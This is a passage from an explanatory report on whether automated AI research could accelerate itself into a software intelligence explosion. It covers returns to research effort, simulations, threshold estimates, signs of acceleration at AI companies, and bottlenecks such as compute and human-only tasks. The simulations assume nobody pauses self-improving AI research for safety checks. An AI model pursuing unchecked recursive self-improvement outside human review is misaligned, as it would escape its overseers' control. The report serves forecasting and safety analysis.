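The last column is there because r alone does not determine the speed. When β is 1, an r of 1.5 requires λ to be 1.5 too, so doubling the number of researchers would multiply discoveries by 2.8. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. If λ is 1 and β is lowered to keep r at 1.5, acceleration takes somewhat longer.

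Small differences in r have large effects. If r is 1.5, the tenfold pace arrives in less than two years. If r is 1.2, it takes more than four years, and efficiency must first rise 100,000-fold, so the process could reach physical or practical limits before then.

These examples start at roughly today's pace of research, but full automation would probably raise the pace immediately, because millions of AI researchers would replace thousands of people. If research started eight times as fast, every duration in the table would be an eighth as long. With β at 1 and r at 1.5, the pace would then rise another tenfold in about two and a half months.

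A jump of that size would matter even if r were below 1. With β at 1 and r at 0.7, progress would start to slow immediately but would take about 2.7 years to fall back to the old pace. Efficiency would rise about 74-fold in the first year, equal to nearly four years of algorithmic progress at the old pace.

### Estimates of r

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. The uncertainty is large, however. The 90% credible intervals, which should contain the true value with 90% probability, are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values below 1.

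Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months. However, a λ above 1 is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 1 and the ratio of λ to β stays the same, their method gives about 23 months instead.

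The data behind these estimates are also crude. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a subfield. That count leaves out advances borrowed from neighbouring fields and gives a leading scientist and a student equal weight. Most estimates also omit improvements made after the main training run, so the true r could be higher.

Growth in compute is a more serious problem, because researchers and chips multiplied over the same years. Some algorithms help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones, so part of the progress that estimates attribute to ideas may have depended on bigger computers. If so, r would be lower than the historical figure in a world with fixed compute.

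Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). One technique might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Davidson accepts that such techniques weaken the case for an explosion but expects the effect to be small. He guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Compute grows too little in that time to inflate the measurements by much. Companies have not published the data that would test this guess.

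Part of what counts as algorithmic progress comes from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer datasets made training 12 times as efficient, and newer model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. However, they used far smaller models than leading companies do and tested them on fairly easy multiple-choice questions. An estimate of r that links efficiency to the number of researchers covers both kinds of progress, but automated researchers might be better at one than the other.

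Even a precise estimate of r would come from conditions very different from those it would be used to predict. Economists have checked the model against growth rates of a few percent a year. Chan and colleagues warn that the model may not apply when the workforce suddenly becomes thousands of times larger, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence.

### Forethought's simulation

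Davidson and Tom Houlden built these uncertainties into a simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The simulation begins when a company fully automates its AI research. They suppose, for illustration, that the company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour grows 900-fold. Compute stays constant from then on, and nobody pauses the work to check it for safety.

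Three quantities largely determine the outcome.

- **The initial speed-up.** Software progress becomes between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
- **The returns to research effort.** Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after reducing it to allow for fixed experimental compute. This makes the chance of further acceleration about 60%.
- **The distance to the limits of software.** Efficiency can improve by a factor of between a million and ten million billion before no further progress is possible. As software approaches the limit, r falls towards zero.

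The simulation draws values from these ranges many times. In about 60% of runs, more than three years of AI progress happen in less than one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years do. The chance of fitting more than three years of progress into four months is about 40%, and the chance for more than ten years is about 10%. All these figures assume that full automation has already happened, so they don't indicate when it will.

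"Three years of progress" means progress at the recent overall rate, to which Davidson and Houlden assume chips and software contributed equally. Since the simulation adds no chips, software has to make six years' worth of progress in one year. An initial speed-up of at least sixfold would achieve this if research stayed at that pace, without any further acceleration. About 60% of Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial speed-up is that high. The result therefore depends on the initial speed-up as much as on r.

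The evidence for the jump is thin. In one survey, five AI researchers' estimates of how much this kind of automation would speed up AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times. Their average estimate rose from 5 to 14 times when they considered particular sources of gains separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments. For another estimate, researchers guessed in interviews that they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. From this and a few other assumptions, the AI 2027 project, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, calculated that software progress would be 21 times as fast.

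Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much weight on its exact numbers. They are more confident that progress averaged over a year could easily be three times as fast as today and might be ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a fundamentally new approach to AI. They say Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted that such an explosion could improve algorithms more than tenfold, whereas Davidson and Houlden expect at least several tenfold improvements in a row.

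### The 15% threshold

Forethought's simulation starts at full automation, which has not happened. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, derives a condition that can also be checked while people still do part of the work. The paper measures AI's ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and traces the effect of a one-point gain through the feedback loop.

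1. More capable AI makes research more productive. How much one point adds is the unknown quantity.
2. More research effort raises algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so 1% more effort eventually yields 1% more efficiency. The return to research is 1.
3. Higher efficiency raises the index. Comparing models' scores with their training compute, they find that the index rises by about 6.5 points when compute grows by a factor of 2.7, the base of natural logarithms. A 1% rise in efficiency should therefore add about 0.065 points.

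If the first one-point gain in the index raises research productivity by 15%, efficiency also rises by 15%, which adds 15 × 0.065, or roughly one more point, to the index. If each point raises productivity by more than 15%, it leads to more than one further point, and AI progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. On this calculation, Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

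Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9% per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 16 successive increases of 9% multiply to about four. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

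The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. The gain also applies only to people's work, and research needs experimental compute too. If labour and compute matter equally, as Cotra assumed in her estimate for Anthropic, four times the labour only doubles research effort, and the gain per point falls to about 4%.

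But an average over 16 points may understate the current effect, because early coding agents helped much less than recent ones. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those points brought a gain of about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is also uncertain. Estimates of the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency range from about 2.5-fold to tenfold for leading models. If the tenfold estimate is right and research effort still tripled each year, the return to research is about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold drops to about 7%, so the same 9% would be enough. However, research effort may also have grown much faster recently, which would reduce the estimated return and raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported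 in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

A return of 1 would also weaken the case for an explosion after full automation. If AI did all the research, and its labour grew in proportion to efficiency, this return would equal r, and an r of 1 is the border between acceleration and slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues count experimental compute as part of research effort, so with a fixed supply of chips the return to AI labour alone would be lower than 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would instead imply acceleration, and the published data are too poor to settle which estimate is closer to the truth.

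Companies could supply much of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The researchers found no data on spending on agents.

### Faster than exponential, but not infinite

When r is above 1, the standard equation implies that efficiency becomes infinite at a definite date. In the example with β at 1 and r at 1.5, this happens after 1.8 years, about two months after the pace has risen tenfold. On a graph, the curve climbs ever more steeply towards a vertical line, called an asymptote, and never crosses it.

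Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects progress to literally become infinite. An equation can describe part of a process well and fail later. Exponential growth, for example, describes a young population until food runs short. The shape of the curve still affects forecasts, because an equation with an asymptote puts nearly all progress in the last few weeks before the critical date, leaving very little time to react.

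Ord shows that growth can keep accelerating without efficiency becoming infinite at any finite date. This happens if each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the total number grows, because there are more colleagues to learn from, and this benefit rises with the logarithm of their number. The percentage growth rate then increases forever, and efficiency eventually passes every level.

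A smooth equation produces this outcome only if it has a rather special form. The outcome becomes normal once the model includes generation time, the time one pass around the feedback loop takes. AI systems improve in steps, as a company finishes a new system and puts it to work. If every step takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number of steps fit before any given date. Each step adds a finite amount, so the total is finite too.

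The effect can be large. If improved systems join the research only once every six months in the earlier example, with β at 1 and r at 1.5, efficiency rises only about 11-fold in two years, by which time the smooth equation has already passed its asymptote. After four years, efficiency has risen about 15,000-fold, compared with 81-fold if it had tripled every year. Growth is still faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite.

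Progress would reach an asymptote only if generation time shrank towards zero quickly enough. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI researchers took two years to double the speed of computers, and then worked twice as fast as a result, the next doubling would take one year and the one after that six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero.

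He considers a path with several phases more plausible. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human researchers. As AI takes over and generation time falls, progress becomes faster than exponential. Once generation time cannot fall any further, progress becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. It eventually levels off as AI approaches some limit.

An explosion is hard to recognise while it is happening. If a measure of AI's ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, the standard model would suggest an approaching asymptote. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, the measure would never reach one. Measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or exclude an asymptote without strong assumptions about the equation behind the growth.

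Ord does not think that growth without an asymptote would be safe, since even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerously fast.

### Signs of acceleration so far

Whether AI progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly linearly. Those ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, on which the programs have improved exponentially.

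Cunningham and colleagues equate 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index with a 2.7-fold increase in effective compute. Steady exponential growth therefore also appears as a straight line on this index, and self-sustaining acceleration would make the line curve upwards. According to Epoch AI, the best score to date has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. On Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, this corresponds to effective compute growing about ninefold every year.

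So far, progress on the index has sped up once rather than accelerating continuously. The faster trend began with OpenAI's first reasoning models, which had learned through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to work through a problem at length before answering. Models that do not use extended reasoning improved by only 6 points a year.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a continuing discussion thread, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist uses this history to question METR's account of Anthropic. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have been the cause. The pace of improvement at Anthropic rose by about the same amount in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic was only then getting the full benefit of reinforcement learning, as OpenAI had a year earlier. If so, METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's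 current acceleration is far too high. A feedback loop should raise the pace repeatedly, whereas a new training method could raise it once. Too little time has passed since late 2025 to tell which explanation fits Anthropic.

The most dramatic sign of acceleration comes from OpenAI. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and measure its errors on text it has not seen. This measure is called the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record in November 2026. He acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that publishing it would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he considered shared safety measures more urgent.

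*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The change is more striking because, under the usual scaling laws, each further increase in compute reduces the loss by less than the one before.

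The sevenfold ratio does not mean that research at OpenAI became seven times as fast, because it depends heavily on how slow the earlier period was, and that period was unusual. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. That drop of 0.08 between two models is slightly more than the slow trend would produce in three and a half years, so progress seems to have stalled for most of the remaining period before February 2026.

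In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong offers an explanation that does not involve AI speeding up research. According to this explanation, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and the company kept acquiring chips. It then solved the problem and applied the improvements and the chips all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. The commenter does not claim to have proved this explanation but thinks any alternative should have to beat it.

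If a backlog explains the rapid decline in loss, the decline should soon return to a slower rate as the backlog runs out, but if AI-assisted research is responsible, it should stay rapid or become steeper. Pachocki wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, so the coming year should be a better test than the last one.

Other companies' records would help too, since they would not all share OpenAI's stall. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He also noted that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. For example, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about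 the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

The mismatch has now reversed, because OpenAI's loss has broken from its trend while broader measures of ability, including Epoch's index, have not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers have hypothesized that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which would affect the indexes but not the loss. Until someone explains the gap, the loss record is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026 but weak evidence that AI research has begun to accelerate itself.

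Forecasters did not expect acceleration to come this soon. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, participants estimated the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Fourteen months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That is well short of threefold, and the estimate covers only one company and uses a different measure, but more than two years of the forecast period remained.

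## What could slow AI research from within

Even if the returns to research effort, r, are above 1, automated research could slow down because, besides their own labour, researchers need chips to test ideas on, time to train the next system, and improvements still within their reach. Cunningham and colleagues list labour, data and several uses of compute as inputs that could run short, and point out that a feedback loop strong enough to speed up research today could weaken later as one of them became scarce.

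### Experimental compute

Testing an idea for a better training method usually takes chips. If a company had ten times as many researchers but no more chips, each could run only a tenth as many experiments. They could compensate by thinking harder before each test, but Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, points out that this works only in some cases. AI could save many experiments if the possibilities have a hidden structure, because past results would then indicate where to look next, but thinking cannot replace testing at all when good ideas are scattered randomly among bad ones.

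Economists represent such trade-offs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [½ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is experimental compute and L is research labour, whether human or AI. All three start at 1. Compute and labour have equal weight, so a 1% increase in either initially raises research effort by 0.5%. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other.

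If compute stays at 1 and the elasticity σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows without limit. Research effort can therefore never exceed ½ raised to the power σ/(σ−1), which equals 2^(σ/(1−σ)). At σ = 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers would only double research effort.

| Elasticity (σ) | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
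|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |

At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product of labour and compute, which is the rule Cotra used for Anthropic. The row for 0.83 matches an example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Getting close to a high ceiling can also take a huge increase in labour. At an elasticity of 0.9, a million times the labour would raise research effort only 88-fold.

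Davidson and Houlden assumed in their simulation that full automation would multiply research labour by 900 and make software progress about eight times as fast. With equal weights on compute and labour, the formula gives an eightfold jump only if the elasticity is about 0.8 or higher. Lowering compute's starting weight from half to a quarter would raise the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 from 2 to 4.

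Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years. Companies that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by buying far more compute per employee, and these companies did. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, well above the threshold of 1. At that elasticity, multiplying labour by a thousand would raise research effort about 330-fold.

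But useful experiments may have to grow as models grow. In their second specification, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could afford at close to the size of its largest training runs. The cost of one such experiment rose faster than salaries, yet companies kept shifting their spending from salaries to compute, as they would if researchers were a poor substitute for large experiments. The estimated elasticity of substitution between the two was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest value it can take. At zero, additional researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments grows too.

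The first specification uses better data. However, if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the estimate, but it did. The second also has a serious flaw. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, so the data cannot show what happens when that number changes.

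In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are the best way to get stronger evidence. One possible experiment would give research teams of different sizes the same compute budget, then ask some to improve a small model and others a model a hundred times larger. If progress depends on total compute, both groups should make similar percentage gains, and extra researchers should help both about equally. If it depends on the number of large experiments, the teams with the larger model should fall behind, and extra researchers should help them very little. Only a company with a great deal of compute could run this experiment at a realistic scale.

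The history of compute growth is evidence against a very low elasticity of substitution between labour and total compute. Tripling every year for ten years would increase experimental compute 59,000-fold. With equal starting weights and an elasticity of 0.5, that increase could at most have doubled the research effort of a fixed staff, so companies would have had little reason to keep buying compute. This argument is weaker against the second specification, because experiments grew along with the models.

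Better algorithms might compensate for the shortage. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and train twice as many test models of a given ability. If experiments on those models stay informative, labour and experiments grow together and the elasticity hardly matters. But in Whitfill and Wu's second specification, each experiment needs nearly as much compute as the largest training run, so better algorithms don't change how many experiments the chips can run. To compensate for the shortage in that case, AI systems would have to become better than people at predicting large-scale results from small tests.

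### Improvements that depend on scale

Many past improvements in algorithms may have paid off only because training runs kept growing. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without particular innovations and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same error rate. Together, the innovations made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for innovations they had not tested brought the total to about 76 times.

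Much of the missing progress appeared at larger scales. The most important innovation was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which began replacing an older design, the LSTM, in 2017. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly easy target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these trends to the training budgets of 2023. At that scale, an early Transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. A better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data would multiply efficiency by another 3.7, and all the innovations that help equally at every scale would together multiply it by only 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, and the two changes whose benefits depend on compute account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is very long, since the largest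 model in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). A small error in the LSTM's trend would change the result considerably.

Some algorithmic improvements save a larger share of compute as training runs grow, so a company can appear to be inventing better algorithms when it is only buying more chips. For example, Gundlach and colleagues assume that a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each piece of text, needs half the compute of an ordinary Transformer at every scale. As training runs grow, the model's advantage over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two. If compute stopped growing, the apparent progress over the LSTM would stop too.

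Rough figures in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* imply that, if compute had stayed fixed, efficiency would have doubled every 13 months from 2017 to 2025, instead of every 7. Most of that slower progress would probably have come from the invention of the Transformer, so that rate could not continue without another invention of similar importance.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes a public contest that provides contrary evidence. Contestants try to train a small model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible. Starting in May 2024, 77 successive records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4, a 32-fold speedup in about two years. The target never changed, so growth in scale cannot explain the speedup. But contestants could tune everything to that one target, and some records came from code that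 used the chips better rather than from methods that needed fewer calculations.

Scale could also affect which ideas researchers discover. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method that works very well in large training runs may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in small ones. Researchers limited to small tests would then discard it, no matter how many researchers there were. If such methods are common, Whitfill and Wu's second specification is closer to the truth.

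Other kinds of progress might avoid this limit. Gundlach and colleagues did not test better training data, reinforcement learning, or innovations from after 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, like Patel and Han's experiments, suggests that improvements in data may account for most software progress. It is not yet known whether those improvements also depend on scale.

### The time each generation takes

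Months-long training runs limit how often better AI systems can join the research. Ord showed that if each generation of AI systems takes at least some minimum time, progress cannot have a vertical asymptote, meaning it cannot become infinite in a finite time. Progress may not have one even if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If the second generation takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on, infinitely many generations still take infinite time.

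A minimum generation time still allows a large speed-up. Suppose efficiency used to triple every year, and a company wants to make ten years of that progress in one, which requires a 59,000-fold gain. If a new system joins the research every three months, each has to be about 16 times as efficient as its predecessor, compared with a 1.3-fold gain over three months at the old pace. If a new system joins every month, each has to be only 2.5 times as efficient as the last. Long training runs make a tenfold speed-up harder because each system has to find much larger improvements before a better one replaces it.

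Some parts of the feedback loop are much slower than others. Ord estimates that replacing today's most advanced chip-making technology would take decades and improving pretraining takes months, while rewriting the software around a model can take seconds. But he expects gains from rewriting that software to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider using better algorithms to shorten training. If efficiency rose tenfold, a training run that once took 90 days could produce an equally capable system in nine. A company that did this would give up the more capable system it could have trained in another 90 days. It could alternate between short and long runs, but only until training times reached their minimum.

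### Work that only people can do

As long as some research tasks need people, those tasks limit the whole process. The standard model in the previous section leaves this out. Tadepalli points out that the model implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026), research instead consists of many tasks. AI can do a share α (alpha) of them, and only people can do the rest. The tasks complement one another, so σ, which now measures how easily one task can replace another, is below 1. If AI labour were unlimited and the human staff stayed at L, research output could not exceed

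L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

If σ is zero, extra work on one task cannot make up for a shortage of work on another. Research can become at most twice as fast when AI can do half the tasks, as with the researcher who spent half the week coding, and at most ten times as fast when it can do 90%. Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61, so plentiful work on automated tasks can make up for some of the shortage on the others. At that value, research can reach at most about 6 times the output of people alone when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times when it can do 90%.

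Reaching these ceilings would take enormous amounts of AI labour. With 90% of tasks automated and AI labour equal to a hundred times the human staff, Tadepalli's full formula gives about 68 times the output of people alone. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore depends on both what Tadepalli calls capability progress, in which AI takes over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, and efficiency progress, in which AI comes to run on less computing power. Without efficiency progress, a fixed supply of chips provides the same amount of AI labour, which has to be spread over a growing number of tasks.

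For each kind of improvement, Tadepalli estimates a return that must exceed 1. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work, and that software accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons. This gives a capability return of 3.45, well above the threshold.

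The efficiency return, which corresponds to r, is much closer to the threshold, at 1.07. Tadepalli combined four estimates of how quickly efficiency improves. The lowest, about 9% a year, counts only the gains in Gundlach and colleagues' study that do not depend on scale, and on its own would give a return of about 0.1. The highest, 3.2-fold a year, is based on the falling price of running open models and on its own would give a return of about 1.4.

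Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from ranges that span the published evidence, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. He warns that the 49% figure is not the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter constraint, because it had the lower return in 80% of the combinations.

The capability estimate may be too optimistic because it assumes that AI learns to do tasks in order of length, so a system that can handle a week-long task can also handle every shorter one. Kirgis and colleagues' agents managed days of engineering but failed at judgments that might take a good researcher an hour. If tasks like these remain hard to automate, the human share of the work will shrink more slowly than time horizons suggest.

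Tadepalli's model also leaves out experimental compute, so its 49% figure is too high if researchers cannot substitute for experiments. But it omits the possibility that AI becomes far better than people at choosing research directions, which could make acceleration more likely. The model assumes some human work always remains, so it does not describe full automation. That work sets a ceiling, which would disappear if AI learned to do every task at least as well as people.

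### Easy improvements running out

AI systems may do useful research on their own but fail to sustain it. Cunningham and Shetty compare them to robots picking apples. A robot can quickly clear the low branches, and may find apples there that people missed, but it can't reach the top of the tree, and adding a second robot of the same height doesn't help.

Let s be the share of possible improvements within an agent's reach, and let h and a be the effort that people and agents have put in, adjusted for how quickly each finds improvements. The share of improvements that nobody has found yet is

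s · e^(−(h + a)) + (1 − s) · e^(−h)

The first term covers the low branches, where both people and agents search, and the second covers the high branches, where only people can search. If s is 0.6, agents working alone can find at most 60% of the improvements. People start more slowly but eventually overtake the agents. A company should therefore spend on agents first, then switch to people once the agents' gains become too small.

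In the models discussed so far, a better AI system speeds up research for as long as the company uses it, but in the apple-picking model it brings a one-time jump. Once agents have cleared the branches they can reach, people continue at their previous proportional rate until a more capable system arrives.

The training competition offers some evidence for this. One human contribution, a method called Muon for adjusting a model's numbers during training, cut training time by 21%, and the developers of several large models later adopted it. Two contributions by AI systems saved only about 1.2% and 0.9%. The average saving across all 77 records was about 4%. In another test, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on a small training program for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found roughly 20 that helped, which together made training about 11% faster. Most were minor adjustments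 to existing settings.

Some agents have achieved more. Google's AlphaEvolve sped up an important part of the code for training the company's Gemini models by 23%. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 could improve an algorithm that people had already optimised by about as much as an expert could in a week to a month, before their progress stalled. Developers have since released considerably stronger models, which should be able to find more difficult improvements.

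Research could accelerate without people if each new AI system made enough new improvements for its successor's gain to be larger than its own. That depends on how many improvements are just beyond current AI's abilities, which nobody has measured. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gain they reconstructed, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which suggests that many of the most valuable improvements are hard to make. In the competition, by contrast, many modest improvements added up to a 32-fold gain.

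People and agents could also help each other in ways the equation leaves out. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that a major human discovery can open up new improvements that agents can easily find. For example, after someone invents a new model design, agents could test thousands of settings for it. Human researchers would still be essential, but each of their discoveries would be worth more.

### Which limits would bind first

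The table lists the limits in the order they would probably start to matter. This order is a judgment, and the position of experimental compute is especially uncertain. A shortage of large experiments may never be a serious obstacle if Whitfill and Wu's first estimate is right, but if their second is right, it already limits what extra researchers can achieve.

| Limit | When it would bind | Quality of the evidence |
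|---|---|---|
| Work that only people can do | Already | Fair for well-specified tasks, poor for judgment |
| Easy improvements running out | Probably within months of each new AI system's release | Mostly small public tests |
| Experimental compute | When AI labour grows much faster than the chips available for experiments, possibly before full automation | Very poor, with estimates of the elasticity from about 0 to 2.58 |
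| Improvements that depend on scale | When progress in algorithms has to outpace growth in computing power | Controlled experiments, but only on very small models |
| Generation time | Probably only at several times today's pace | Clear in theory, and easy for companies to measure, but little public data |

Better AI systems can ease the first two limits in the table by doing more of the remaining human work and finding harder improvements. The other three are harder for better AI to remove. More experiments and larger training runs need more chips, and the supply of chips depends on factories, electricity and money, which software research cannot provide by itself. Automated research could therefore speed up sharply as AI takes over the last human tasks, then slow down when it runs short of chips for large experiments.

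## Whether faster AI research improves AI at other work

AI research could become ten times as fast and still produce systems that are very good at AI research but only slightly better at running a hospital. How much they improve at other work depends on how much of their research skill carries over.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues divide AI's abilities into narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, and broad capabilities, which produce economic output. Better algorithms raise both, but only narrow capabilities help to improve algorithms further. Whether the acceleration sustains itself therefore depends only on narrow capabilities. A system that could only find better training methods would sustain it as well as one that also had broad capabilities, so research can accelerate without faster economic growth.

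Broad capabilities accelerate only if a stricter condition holds. Let the pass-through be the percentage by which broad ability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues add a term called the superelasticity, which measures how the pass-through changes as efficiency grows. The condition is then

strength of the research feedback + superelasticity > 1

If the superelasticity is zero, AI's broad ability improves faster whenever research speeds up. If it is negative, each improvement in algorithms helps less with ordinary work than the one before.

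Suppose the feedback strength is 1.3 and the superelasticity is −0.5. Research accelerates because the feedback strength is above 1, but broad ability improves more and more slowly because the sum of the two numbers, 0.8, is below 1. In the table, every quantity starts at 1.

| Algorithmic efficiency | Pace of efficiency growth | Pass-through | Pace of growth in broad ability | Broad ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
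| 10 | 2.0 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 6.9 |

With these numbers, broad ability can never exceed 7.4 times its starting level, however efficient the algorithms become.

Cunningham and colleagues think the pass-through could fall if larger training runs were enough to make AI better than people at improving algorithms, while a shortage of data held it back at other work. For AI ability as a whole, their best guess is that the superelasticity is close to zero, because ability has risen steadily with the logarithm of training compute. But they measure ability by benchmarks, which need answers that someone can score, so this evidence may be a poor guide to work that is hard to score.

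They also say that dividing ability into two kinds is a strong simplification. Fast progress would probably extend to other tasks whose results are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming. They think this limited acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

### Reed's argument from practice

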